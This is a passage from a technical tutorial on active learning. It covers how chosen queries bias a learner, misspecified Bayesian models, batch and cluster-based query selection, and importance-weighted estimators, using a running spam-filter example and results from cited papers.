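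This failure depends on how the scores are spaced. If the scams scored 30 to 32, a drop to 35 would make a scam the nearest message, and the learner could discover them. The learner also stays stuck forever only if the supply of newsletters is endless. A pool of 10,000 messages contains only 500 newsletters, and after labelling them all the learner would turn to the scams. It would then need about 250 scams to outweigh the 250 legitimate newsletters, bringing the total to some 760 labels. With random questions, about 320 labels are enough to prefer 21 over 50 with 95 per cent confidence, so the chosen questions do worse even in a finite pool.

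Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse with many features, because a group of inputs is then easier to miss. They propose drawing questions at random from clusters of similar inputs.

Disagreement-based algorithms avoid the trap in another way, as Dasgupta explains. After the ten opening labels, every cut-off between 19 and 81 is still possible. These cut-offs classify the scams differently, so the algorithm requests the label of the first scam that arrives. If no rule is perfect, some of the labels it infers instead of requesting may be wrong, but all the remaining cut-offs would assign those same labels. A wrong label therefore changes their error counts by the same amount and doesn't affect their ranking.

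### Averages that come out too low

Choosing what to sample can distort even a plain average. Suppose a learner compares two options, and each answer about either option is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so both have a true value of 0. The learner samples each option once, then samples whichever scored higher again, tossing a coin if they tie. It then averages the answers for each option.

If one option's first answer is +1, its chance of a second sample is 3/4. The other option's answer is −1 half the time, which guarantees the second sample, and +1 half the time, when the coin toss gives the first option a 1/2 chance. By the same reasoning, the chance is 1/4 after a first answer of −1. A second answer is 0 on average, so taking one halves the option's expected average.

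| First answer | Chance of a second sample | Expected final average |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 3/4 | 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 = 5/8 |
| −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 × (−1/2) + 3/4 × (−1) = −7/8 |

The two rows are equally likely, so the expected final average is (5/8 − 7/8)/2 = −1/8. A lucky start usually leads to more sampling, which pulls the average back towards 0, while an unlucky start is usually left uncorrected.

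In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove that, under two broad conditions, every option's average is too low in expectation, except for options whose number of samples does not depend on their own answers. The first condition is that, other things being equal, a higher average never makes the learner drop an option it would otherwise have sampled. The second is that when the learner passes over an option, that option's past answers do not affect which of the others it picks. Their smallest example uses answers of 0 and 1 at even odds and has a bias of −1/16, which is equivalent to −1/8 on a scale from −1 to +1, since that scale is twice as wide.

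A filter that checks more mail from senders whose first messages were spam would therefore underestimate each sender's spam rate on average. This effect occurs alongside the winner's curse, the tendency of the best-looking option to be overrated. In the example with two options, the higher of the two final averages has an expected value of +3/8. Which option has the higher average varies from run to run, and each option on its own is still underrated on average.

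More data may not remove the bias. Nie and colleagues simulated a learner that always samples the option with the highest average so far. With two options, and single answers that had a standard deviation of 1, the bias was −0.29 after 8 samples and −0.20 after 1,000. An option that starts badly may never be sampled again. When the learner chose at random a tenth of the time, the bias nearly disappeared in long runs.

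Removing the bias also does not necessarily make an estimate more accurate. Nie and colleagues tried taking two samples at every step, using one to decide what to sample next and only the other for the average. This removed the bias but discarded half the data, and with 16 samples the mean squared error was 7 per cent higher than before. A method that explicitly models the selection rule cut the squared error by more than half, but the designer must know the rule and add random noise to it.

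### When a Bayesian can ignore the selection

MacKay's *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* offers a reply to these worries, which is that a Bayesian learner with a correct model may ignore how it chose its queries. Suppose the learner asks about inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and receives answers $y_1, y_2, \dots$. Under a hypothesis $\theta$, the probability of the whole record is

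$$\prod_t q(x_t \mid \text{record so far})\; p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta),$$

where $q$ is the rule for choosing queries. The rule uses only past inputs and answers, so its factors are the same for every $\theta$ and cancel out of Bayes' rule. The posterior is what it would have been if somebody had fixed the same inputs in advance.

This is an application of the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on hypotheses only through the probability of the data under each hypothesis. The essay *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* illustrates it with a coin that lands tails five times and then heads. A fair coin has an 11 per cent chance of at least five tails if the plan was to flip six times, but a 3 per cent chance of at least five tails before the first head if the plan was to stop at the first head. A conventional significance test therefore gives different results for the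 same flips. For a coin with probability $p$ of tails, the probability of this exact sequence is $p^5(1-p)$ under both plans, so a Bayesian draws the same conclusion either way.

The bias of −1/8 is consistent with the principle because the two concern different averages. The bias is an average over many runs with the true value fixed at 0. A Bayesian starts from one record and averages over the true values that could have produced it. Suppose an option's chance of answering +1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After a single −1, its expected value is −1/3. The true values of all the options that the learner abandons after a single −1 also average −1/3, even though it abandoned them because of that answer.

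The argument holds only if the record contains everything that influenced the choice of queries. If the owner volunteers messages because they already know the messages are spam, the choice carries information about the labels, and its factor no longer cancels.

It also requires a correct model, and the problem is harder to avoid when the model is wrong. Take again the learners that fit $\beta x^2$ and $\beta x$ to the curve $y = x^2$ plus noise, now with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both get the most information about $\beta$ at $x = 1$, where it affects the answer most, so both query that point every time and arrive at $\beta = 1$. This is correct for the curve, but the best value for the line over the whole range is 0.75. More answers at $x = 1$ reduce the line learner's uncertainty about its slope without correcting it. Leaving out the noise, the line's mean squared error is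 0.0333 with $\beta = 1$, nearly three times the 0.0125 it would have with $\beta = 0.75$.

The selection rule cancels out of Bayes' rule for both learners. But when no hypothesis is true, the posterior converges on the one that fits best at the inputs the learner has seen, and the selection rule determines those inputs. This happens in the mail example because no cut-off classifies all four groups correctly. If the scams had been legitimate mail, the same queries would have led to a perfect cut-off at 50.

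### How much damage a wrong model does

Sloman and colleagues measured the effect of choosing queries in simulations of Bayesian adaptive design, which scores queries as BALD does. They generated data from quadratic curves and fitted straight lines, quadratics or cubics, with 1,000 experiments of 100 queries each. When they fitted quadratics or cubics, both of which include the true curve, adaptive queries reduced the risk faster than random ones, and both ended at the same level. When they fitted straight lines, which cannot match a quadratic curve, adaptive queries ended with a higher risk than random ones.

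The excess risk was larger when the model was further from the truth. The queries in these regressions do not depend on the answers, so the increase came from the same lopsided sample doing more harm, not from a worse choice of queries.

A similar pattern appeared in a simulation of preference learning. The learner asked simulated people whether they would accept gambles, chosen from a set of 200, that each had one possible gain and one possible loss. It assumed that people follow expected utility theory, weighing outcomes by their probabilities. When the simulated people did, adaptive queries worked well. When they instead followed cumulative prospect theory, which allows for distorted probabilities and describes such choices better, adaptive queries led to systematically worse predictions than random ones. The same mismatch could arise when a learner asks about moral preferences.

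Assuming more noise than there really was reduced the problem in both settings. In the regressions, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 removed the excess risk. The improvement was almost the same when Sloman and colleagues kept the original queries and changed only the noise assumption, so better queries explain little of it. The risk in these tests was the log loss on new observations, which penalizes confident mistakes, and a model that assumes a lot of noise makes few confident predictions. The predicted curve may be hardly any better, so this remedy suits a designer who needs reliable uncertainty estimates more than one who needs accurate predictions. Assuming more noise also slows learning.

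Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, look for better queries instead. Let $f^*$ be the true function, $\bar f$ the best one in the class and $\hat f$ the one learned. Averaged over the population, the squared error splits into three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f).$$

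The first term is the error of the best available function, which no choice of queries can reduce. The second is the error from failing to find that function. The third is positive if the two errors tend to have the same sign and negative if they tend to have opposite signs. For the line with $\beta = 1$, the terms are 0.0125, 0.0208 and 0.

Their acquisition function multiplies the expected information by two factors, one favouring a representative sample and the other favouring queries expected to reduce the third term. They compared it with random queries, queries chosen only for expected information, and queries chosen using expected information and the representativeness factor. With misspecified models, the full function had the lowest error in all three tasks, which were fitting a curve, locating sources of sound and modelling how a drug passes through the body. In the sound and drug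 tasks, its sample was the least representative of the four, so matching the population is not the only way to reduce a learner's error.

Their explanation is less convincing for the curve. They fitted a straight line to it, and for linear regression the third term is zero whatever the queries, so the improvement on that task must have another source. The method also has settings that affect one another, and Tang and colleagues have no automatic way to choose them.

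*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) addresses corrupted answers and wrong assumptions about noise. A designer uses the model both to choose queries and to interpret answers, and the paper changes both steps. The main version of its method replaces the usual likelihood with a loss that gives less weight to answers far from the model's predictions. An answer three typical deviations away gets about a third of the full weight. In one demonstration, the task was to locate two objects from signal measurements, some of them corrupted. The robust method found both objects, but the standard method did not. Across the paper's experiments, the robust method did about as well as the standard one when the model was correct and usually better when it was wrong.

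Discounting surprising answers helps when those answers are mistakes. But in the inbox example, the first scam would also surprise a filter that was confident about low-scoring mail, and the filter might discount the one answer that could correct it. A designer therefore needs some idea of what is wrong with the model before choosing a remedy.

### Four parts of the risk

Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026), in *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, use an existing bound to separate the ways in which a learned rule can fail. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the risk of a rule $h$ satisfies

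$$R(h) \le \hat R_S(h) + d(P,Q) + 2\,\mathrm{Rad} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\log(4/\delta)}{m}}.$$

- $\hat R_S(h)$ is the training error, the average loss on the labelled sample.
- $d(P,Q)$ is the gap between the population $P$ and the distribution $Q$ of the queries. It is the largest difference between the two in the average of any function from some chosen set, such as the losses of the available rules.
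- $\mathrm{Rad}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules could fit purely random labels.
- The last term allows for chance. It shrinks as the number of labels $m$ grows, and $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the loss.

For the learner stuck at 50, the training error is zero, cut-offs are a simple class, and the last term vanishes with enough labels, so only the gap remains. The cut-off of 21 misclassifies about 2.5 per cent of all mail but about half of the newsletters near 50, so the gap is at least 47.5 percentage points. This makes the bound far too loose to estimate the risk, but it does show that the problem comes from the gap.

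The gap need not vanish as labels accumulate, even if every part of the population eventually has some chance of a query. Machnio and colleagues make this assumption, which the stuck learner violates, and wrongly conclude that it is enough. Suppose the learner spends one query in ten on a random message and the rest on newsletters near 50. Every kind of mail now has a chance of a query, but newsletters still dominate the sample however large it grows. On that sample, the cut-off of 50 is wrong 0.5 per cent of the time and the cut-off of 21 about 45 per cent, so the learner still chooses 50. A few random questions reveal the scams, but the learner must also reweight the answers to correct the rule.

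The bound's terms cannot be computed for neural networks, so Machnio and colleagues tracked rough substitutes for them on several image collections. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, methods that choose typical images did best up to about 5,000 labels, when the sample still represented the collection poorly. Methods based on uncertainty did best beyond about 30,000. With image features from a pretrained network, the changes between phases came earlier, the last at about 11,000 labels instead of 38,000. A designer can use the order of the phases, but the label counts varied too much between datasets to be useful. The substitutes have different units, and the researchers rescaled each by its own variation before comparing them, so the comparison does not show which term contributes most to the actual risk.

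### Warning signs

A designer can look for several signs of distortion while the learner is still running.

- A kind of input is common in the pool but missing from the labels. Sorting the mail by sender, language or cluster makes this visible. In the example, scams make up 5 per cent of the pool and none of the fifty labels. The average distance from pool inputs to their nearest labelled neighbour, which Machnio and colleagues track, is quicker to compute but could miss this, because every scam lies within five points of the labelled letter at 19.
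- The rule does much better on its queried labels than on a few random ones. The cut-off of 50 makes no mistakes on its own labels, but a hundred random messages would expose at least one mistake more than 99 per cent of the time.
- Different opening samples lead to different rules. Five separate sets of ten random messages would all miss the scams only about 8 per cent of the time.
- New answers surprise the model more than it expected. For a correct Bayesian model, the average log loss on new answers, measured before the model learns from them, should match the average entropy of its predictions. This holds even for chosen queries.
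- Predictions fail where the model expected to learn little. The straight-line learner that always asks at $x = 1$ would pass the log-loss check, because its predictions there are right. One question at $x = 0.5$ would be more revealing, since the line predicts 0.5 and the true value is 0.25. If the noise is large, the designer would have to repeat the question.
- Options with low averages have very few answers. Sampling them again, whatever their averages, shows whether they are really worse or only had a bad start.

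## Choosing first questions, batches and samples from clusters

The filter that learned a cut-off of 50 never queried the scams because its ten starting messages contained none. Any query rule that relies on the model's predictions carries this risk. Such a rule selects inputs with uncertain predictions, but the model often makes confident but wrong predictions on kinds of input missing from the starting set.

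### What the starting set leaves out

A larger random first sample helps, but not much when the class of interest is rare. Silcock and Löwe (2026) point out in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* that 1,000 random documents contain about ten examples of a class that makes up 1 per cent of a collection. Most people therefore search for their first examples by keyword, but keywords can miss relevant documents too. For news about contraception, "the pill" is too ambiguous to be useful, while "birth control" finds articles heavily skewed towards Catholic views.

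Silcock and Löwe tested whether later queries make up for such a start. In one task, a small pretrained language model had to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34 per cent of a collection of social media comments. The starting set held 50 comments from outside this class and 50 examples of hate speech, all directed at Muslims, so hate speech against other religious groups had to be found through the queries. In the other task, the model had to find World and Sports news, which the researchers had reduced to 1 per cent of the articles, and all 50 starting examples of the class were World news. Each strategy then chose ten batches of 100 documents, and the researchers repeated every experiment 25 times. The table gives the share of test documents in each subgroup that the final classifier found.

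| Strategy | Documents it asks about | Sports (missing from start) | Other religions (missing from start) | Muslims (in start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 56% | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | Probability nearest 0.5 | 90% | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | Predictions that vary under dropout | 87% | 9% | 23% |
| Core-Set | Farthest from any labelled document | 90% | 16% | 30% |
| BADGE | Uncertain and unlike one another | 91% | 10% | 22% |
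| CAL | Predictions unlike those for similar labelled documents | 86% | 14% | 20% |
| DAL | Easiest to tell apart from the labelled set | 91% | 55% | 53% |
| Balanced DAL, version 1 | DAL, half from each predicted class | 91% | 37% | 34% |
| Balanced DAL, version 2 | DAL, on a pool with equal predicted classes | 90% | 12% | 29% |

On the news data, every strategy except random selection recovered the missing subgroup, probably because a few labelled sports articles are enough to recognise the rest. On hate speech, only discriminative active learning (DAL) and the first of its balanced versions did better than random selection. DAL trains a second classifier to distinguish labelled documents from unlabelled ones, and asks about those it most confidently classifies as unlabelled. It doesn't use the main model's predicted probabilities, so it can still select documents that the main model confidently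 misclassifies. Core-Set doesn't use them either, yet it recovered only 16 per cent, and Silcock and Löwe could not explain the difference.

The 2 per cent figure for least confidence overstates the effect of the biased start, because the strategy found only 5 per cent of the hate speech even from a start that covered all the religions. The mix of examples it selected is better evidence of that effect. The missing subgroups accounted for 64 per cent of the hate speech in the pool, but only 39 per cent of what least confidence selected, compared with 93 per cent of what DAL selected.

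DAL did worse than least confidence on the news task. It selected 83 documents from the rare class, against 219 for least confidence, and its F1 score was 0.63 against 0.73. On hate speech, fewer than one in five of the comments that each classifier flagged belonged to the class. The differences that mattered there also did not show up in F1, since neither DAL's 0.16 nor random selection's 0.13 was significantly worse than the best score, 0.18 for the first balanced version. DAL is still a better choice than uncertainty sampling for a designer who starts from a keyword search and has a hard class to find.

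When the class is less rare, the designer can spread the first questions over clusters of similar inputs. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, did this for object detection in aerial photographs, using image features from a pretrained model. Their first 50 images gave an accuracy score of 43.8 out of 100, compared with 37.2 for random ones. By the fifth round the scores were 56.9 and 56.4. For medical scans, *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) reports that clustered starts match or beat random ones, often by a small margin, and vary less between runs. So clustering the first set is worth an afternoon's work, mainly for designers who can run only one or two rounds.

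The features matter more than the clustering method. Machnio and colleagues picked the most typical image from each cluster in a collection with 100 categories. This barely beat random selection when they used features from one pretrained network, but reached over 50 per cent accuracy with the same number of labels when they used features from another.

### Why the highest scores come in copies

Annotators usually label messages in batches, because retraining after every answer is slow and several annotators can work in parallel. But an acquisition function scores each message as if it were the only one to be labelled, so if a newsletter scores highest, its copies rank just below it. Labelling one copy would make the others less informative, but the learner chooses the whole batch before it receives any labels.

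Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, demonstrated this with a collection of handwritten digits that contained three slightly noisy copies of every image. With batches of ten, taking the highest BALD scores did worse than random selection. Their remedy scores the batch as a whole, by the information that all its answers together would give about the parameters:

$$\text{BatchBALD}(x_1,\dots,x_b) = H[y_1,\dots,y_b \mid x_1,\dots,x_b, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{b} H[y_i \mid x_i,\theta].$$

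Suppose the inbox holds two near-copies of the bookseller's offer and a bank notice. The four filters give each copy spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and give the notice 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The BALD scores are 0.53 bits for each copy and 0.28 for the notice, so a batch of the top two contains both copies. Together, the copies score only 0.74 bits, because both answers distinguish the first two filters from the last two. One copy and the notice together score 0.81 bits, so BatchBALD chooses that pair.

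Trying every possible batch would take far too long, so the program adds one message at a time, each time choosing the one that raises the joint score most. A message adds less to the score as the batch grows, and for scores with this property the method reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the best possible batch's score.

On the ordinary digits, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and BALD in batches of ten needed 250. BatchBALD's drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because the joint entropy sums over every combination of answers. Ten messages with two possible labels each have 1,024 combinations, and twenty have over a million. The program samples combinations when there are too many to list, but this makes the scores noisier.

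### Random draws in proportion to score

A much cheaper remedy is to draw the batch at random, giving each message a chance that rises with its score. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, recommend drawing message $i$, with score $s_i$, with probability

$$p_i \propto s_i^{\beta}.$$

Setting $\beta$ to 0 gives ordinary random sampling, and very large values give the top-scoring batch. Suppose the pool has 20 copies of the offer at 0.53 bits each, 200 varied messages at 0.28 bits each, and nothing else worth asking about. The top-scoring batch of twenty is all copies. With $\beta = 1$, the copies make up 16 per cent of the total score, so a batch of twenty contains about three of them.

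Choosing 100 images out of 10,000 took 0.2 seconds this way and nearly an hour and a half with BatchBALD. On a digit dataset with repeated images, the draws clearly beat the top-scoring batch and came close to BatchBALD. But they don't enforce variety, so if most of the high-scoring images are copies, most of the batch will be too.

Kirsch and colleagues also measured how quickly scores go out of date. They froze the scores of a model trained on 20 digits and kept choosing from the frozen list. The frozen list matched one-at-a-time selection for about 20 further labels and then did worse. When the model started with 120 labels, the list matched one-at-a-time selection for 50 more. Batches should therefore be small at first and can grow later.

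### Which method suits which budget

Hu and Mussmann compared batch methods on 11 datasets, starting from 20 or 100 labels and adding ten batches of 10 or 20. BatchBALD took longer to choose one batch of 20 than their own method took to choose all ten, and with batches of 10 it was not among the best. Random draws with $\beta = 1$ improved BALD but made EPIG worse. EPIG's top-scoring batches were statistically tied with the best Bayesian method in 68 per cent of comparisons, while the random draws were tied with it in 43 per cent. A better $\beta$ might have changed this result, but a designer who can collect the labels only once cannot tune it.

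Their own method chooses one message, fills in an imagined answer drawn from the model, refits, and chooses the next. It does this with ten sets of imagined answers and averages the scores, so choosing a batch of 20 takes about 200 times as much scoring as simply taking the 20 top-scoring messages. Among the Bayesian methods, it was best or level with the best almost every time. Against simpler rules, it was best or level with the best 88 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for least confidence, 36 for random selection and 29 for Core-Set, which spreads queries out without regard to uncertainty. Because the researchers designed the winning method, its result calls for more caution than Core-Set's poor one, in which they had no such stake.

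Spreading queries out also requires a sensible measure of distance. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) reports that the Core-Set procedure worked much better on nearly all datasets when it measured distances between the model's predicted probabilities instead of between the raw inputs. The exception was a dataset on which the model's early predictions were close to random.

With very few labels, uncertainty itself is the weak part. In clustering tasks where the learner asks how similar two items are, *Cold-Start Active Correlation Clustering* (2025) found that entropy did very well when 1 per cent of the information was available at the start, and much worse with 0.1 per cent or none. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024), in *Uncertainty Herding*, avoid having to guess when to switch methods. They choose the labelled set $S$ to maximise

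$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} U(x_n)\,\max_{x' \in S} k_\sigma(x_n, x'),$$

where $U$ is the model's uncertainty about an input and $k_\sigma$ is a similarity that fades over a distance $\sigma$. A good set therefore has a labelled example near every uncertain input. Early on, calibration makes $U$ almost the same everywhere, and the method simply covers the pool. As labels accumulate, $\sigma$ shrinks until each example covers little besides itself, which turns the method into uncertainty sampling. On five image collections it beat or matched the specialised methods at nearly every budget.

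For the inbox, with fifty answers in all, a sensible plan is to start with a clustered or random sample and then use batches of one or two. BatchBALD is computationally feasible at that size. With batches of a hundred, the practical choice for BALD is to remove obvious duplicates and then use random draws.

### Sampling from a tree of clusters

None of these batch methods guarantees that the learner will discover the scams. Dasgupta and Hsu designed hierarchical sampling to provide that guarantee. It picks examples to ask about at random within each cluster, and changes only how often it picks from each cluster.

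1. Build a tree of clusters. Begin with every message on its own and keep merging the two most similar clusters until one holds the whole pool. This needs no labels.
2. Treat the whole pool as one cluster, draw messages from it at random and ask about them. Count each answer towards every cluster in the tree that contains the message.
3. From the counts, compute confidence limits on the share of each label in each cluster. Split a mixed cluster into its branches when this lowers the estimated error and the answers are numerous enough to trust.
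4. Pick the next cluster with probability proportional to its size times the upper limit on its error, then draw a message from it at random. Once a cluster looks pure, its limit falls and most questions go elsewhere.
5. When the budget runs out, give every message the majority label of its cluster. Any classifier can then train on the fully labelled pool.

In the four-group mail, letters and scams fall into the same branch, where one message in ten is a scam. If the learner asks about 29 random messages in that branch, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one is a scam.

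The guarantee compares the learner with the best set of clusters in the tree. Let $Q$ be any set of $|Q|$ clusters that together cover the pool, and let $\epsilon(Q)$ be the share of messages that would be wrong if each cluster took its majority label. For any $\eta \ge \epsilon(Q)$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner's labels have an error of at most

$$(\beta+1)\,\epsilon(Q) + \eta \quad\text{after on the order of}\quad \frac{\beta+1}{\beta-1}\cdot\frac{|Q|}{\eta}\ \text{labels},$$

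times a logarithmic factor that includes $\delta$. Here $\beta$ is not the exponent used for random draws. It sets how much worse than the alternatives a cluster's label may be before the algorithm refuses to rely on it, and the experiments use 2. In words, if a few clusters are nearly pure, the number of labels depends on how many such clusters there are and hardly on the size of the pool. The learner does not have to know in advance which clusters they are.

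Five pure clusters would cover the four groups of mail, because the newsletters split in two at 50. For an error of 2.5 per cent, the formula gives 600 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, so it guarantees nothing for an owner who will answer fifty questions. The guarantee is also weak if the clusters do not match the labels. Dasgupta and Hsu prove it for draws in proportion to cluster size, without the preference for impure clusters in step 4.

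That preference can delay a useful split. Suppose the pool has two clusters of equal size. In cluster A, 5 per cent of messages have the minority label, and splitting A would separate them perfectly. Cluster B is half spam and half not, and no split improves it. Step 4 sends ten questions to B for every one to A, so out of 110 questions A gets 10. Random sampling would give A 55 and find the useful split sooner. However, missing that split adds only 2.5 percentage points of error, compared with the 25 points that B causes either way. Dasgupta and Hsu show that, in general, either the adaptive rule samples the improvable regions at least half as often as random sampling would, or its error is already at most about twice that of the best clusters.

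In their experiments on 10,000 handwritten digits, the learner used 400 labels to find 50 clusters with about 12 per cent error. It beat random sampling, and it beat queries near the boundary until about 2,000 labels, when the remaining clusters mixed digits that are easily confused. On four pairs of newsgroups it also beat random sampling, but only after the researchers replaced raw word counts with better descriptions of the text. The largest gain came in a search for rare categories among 43,500 records, where the smallest of seven classes had about six members. Finding at least one example of every class took 880 queries, compared with over 8,000 with random sampling.

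### Reserving a share for random draws

Hierarchical sampling still occasionally queries clusters that look pure, because only further draws could show that they are mixed. The ordinary query loop has no such safeguard, so the designer has to add one by reserving some queries for messages drawn at random from the whole pool.

The size of the reserve depends on the smallest group that the designer must not miss. If that group makes up a share $g$ of the pool, about $3/g$ random draws give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one member. The scams make up 5 per cent of the mail, so they require about 60 draws, or 12 per cent of a budget of 500 queries. The opening sample counts towards this total. Most of the draws should come early, while there are still queries left to follow up a discovery.

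If $3/g$ is more than about a fifth of the budget, it is better to choose questions from clusters than at random. An owner who can answer fifty questions could use twenty on random messages and still miss the scams 36 per cent of the time. One random message from each of twenty clusters would be certain to include a scam if the scams had a cluster to themselves. For a group of 1 per cent, which needs 300 random draws, asking the owner for an example may be even quicker.

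Discovery alone does not fix the rule, so the designer should also record how the learner chose each query. Weights can correct an unbalanced sample only if every message had some chance of being queried.

Reserving a share $\rho$ of queries for random selection, while keeping the same number of chosen queries, multiplies the total by at most $1/(1-\rho)$. Reserving a tenth therefore adds at most 11 per cent, and a fifth at most 25 per cent. The increase is usually smaller because random answers also train the model, so fewer chosen ones are needed. If one chosen answer is worth five random ones, reserving a tenth adds about 9 per cent.

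## Reweighting the answers to remove the bias

If the learner stuck at a cut-off of 50 adds a few random messages to its queries, it discovers the scams but keeps the wrong cut-off, because newsletters still dominate its sample. If it also records its probability of asking about each message, it can correct the imbalance by weighting the answers. When it asks about one in ten messages of some kind, each answer stands for ten messages and should count ten times. This factor, one divided by the probability of asking, is the importance weight.

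### Weights for a stream

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) applied the idea to inputs that arrive one at a time. For each new message, the algorithm does the following.

1. Set a probability $p$ of asking, based on the message and the record so far.
2. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, and ask for the label only on heads.
3. Store the answer with a weight of $1/p$.
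4. Fit the rule with the lowest weighted loss on the stored answers.

After $T$ messages, the weighted loss of a rule $f$ is

$$\hat R_w(f) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{a_t}{p_t}\, L(y_t, f(x_t)),$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the learner asked about message $t$ and 0 if it did not. A message with loss $L$ contributes $L/p$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is $p \times L/p = L$, exactly what it would be if the learner labelled everything. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed rule, however the learner sets $p$, as long as $p$ is never zero.

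In the four-group example, suppose 1,000 messages arrive: 450 letters, 50 scams, 50 newsletters and 450 advertisements. The learner queries every newsletter and a random tenth of the other messages, so it gets 145 answers on average.

| | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes among the answers | 5 scams | 25 newsletters |
| Unweighted error | 3.4% | 17.2% |
| Weighted mistakes | 5 × 10 = 50 | 25 × 1 = 25 |
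| Weighted error | 5.0% | 2.5% |

Without weights, the learner picks 50. With them, it recovers the true error rates and picks 21.

These figures are averages, and a single run can go wrong. In about 11 per cent of runs, the learner asks about two scams or fewer, and the cut-off of 50 still looks better. If it asked about only one in a hundred of the other messages, it would see no scams in 61 per cent of runs, and any single scam would count as a hundred. The estimate would still be right on average but nearly useless in any one run, so $p$ needs a minimum value.

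Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that if $p$ never falls below $p_{\min}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every rule in a finite class $H$ satisfies

$$|\hat R_w(f) - r(f)| \le \frac{\sqrt 2}{p_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

As $T$ grows, all the weighted losses approach the true risks, so the learner converges to the best rule in its class for any population. By this bound, a floor of $p_{\min} = 0.1$ could multiply the number of messages needed by a hundred. The bound is pessimistic, because if the unweighted loss is between 0 and 1, the variance of the weighted loss is at most $1/p_{\min}$, which suggests a factor nearer ten.

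Weights do not prevent overfitting. Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, bound the resulting gap between the weighted training loss and the true risk. They imagine two messages at every step, with a coin toss deciding which the learner sees, and measure how much information the final rule's loss gives about the tosses, which is a lot if the rule has memorised its examples. Their bound can be much tighter than one based on the size of the class, but it also contains the factor $1/p_{\min}$ and holds only on average over runs.

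### Setting the probability

Beygelzimer and colleagues' main method sets $p$ without a fixed floor. It keeps every rule whose weighted loss is within a shrinking margin of the best. For each message, $p$ is the largest difference in loss between any two remaining rules, using whichever label makes that difference larger. Answers therefore get large weights only when the remaining rules' losses are close, which limits the effect of those weights. Suppose the remaining rules' losses range from 0.30 to 0.35 if the message is spam and from 0.60 to 0.70 if it is not. The largest difference is 0.10, so the learner asks with probability 0.1. The answer gets a weight of 10, but it can shift the comparison between two remaining rules by at most 10 × 0.10 = 1, no more than an ordinary answer could.

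With the simple loss, $p$ is 1 if any two remaining rules disagree and 0 otherwise, so the method becomes a disagreement-based algorithm like those described earlier. The method is more useful for graded losses such as the logistic loss, which those algorithms did not handle.

There are two guarantees. The best rule very probably stays among the candidates, and the learner needs at most a constant factor more messages than a passive learner that labels them all. For many losses, the number of labels it requests out of $T$ messages is also of order

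$$r^* T + \sqrt{T\ln(|H|T/\delta)},$$

times a factor that includes a version of the disagreement coefficient, where $r^*$ is the risk of the best rule. If some rule is nearly perfect, the number of labels is roughly the square root of the number of messages. If the best rule has a risk of 0.1, the learner must label on the order of a tenth of the stream, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that no active learner can avoid this in the worst case.

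In a test on handwritten 3s and 5s, with 2,000 training images and a linear classifier, the method matched a passive learner that saw every label, while requesting fewer than a third of them. A second version trains ten decision trees on the first tenth of the data, then always requests the label when the trees disagree and requests it with probability 0.1 when they agree. On the same images, it matched passive learning with 65.6 per cent of the labels. This version is the better starting point for most designers because it is easier to build, needing only a committee of classifiers, a way to make random choices and a learning program that accepts weights.

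### Why a pool needs different weights

When the learner chooses from a pool, it removes each message as it labels it, so the simple weights no longer correct the bias. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, $M$ the number of answers, and $q_m$ the probability with which the learner chose its $m$-th message from those that remained. The obvious weight is $1/(Nq_m)$.

Suppose a fixed filter has losses of 4, 1, 1 and 2 on a pool of four messages, with a mean of 2, and the learner draws messages evenly at random without replacement. On the first draw, each message has probability 1/4 and weight 1, so the draw contributes 2 on average. On the second, each remaining message has probability 1/3 and weight 3/4, so the draw contributes 1.5 on average. If the learner draws all four, the weights are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the estimate averages 1.25, even though all four losses are then known. The estimate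 is too low because a later draw can represent only the messages still in the pool, while the target is the mean of the whole pool.

One way out is to put each message back after labelling it. But then the learner may choose it again, and a second copy of the same answer adds nothing. Farquhar and colleagues instead add the losses that the learner already knows. Their plain unbiased risk estimator, PURE, averages the terms

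$$a_m = \frac{L_m}{N q_m} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t<m} L_t,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th message drawn. The first part estimates the contribution of the remaining messages, and the second is the exact contribution of those already labelled. Every term is an unbiased estimate of the risk.

PURE has an awkward feature, which is that early draws count more than late ones for no good reason. With two even draws from the pool of four, the first has a weight of 1.25 and the second 0.75. The levelled version, LURE, combines the same terms in different proportions to remove this imbalance:

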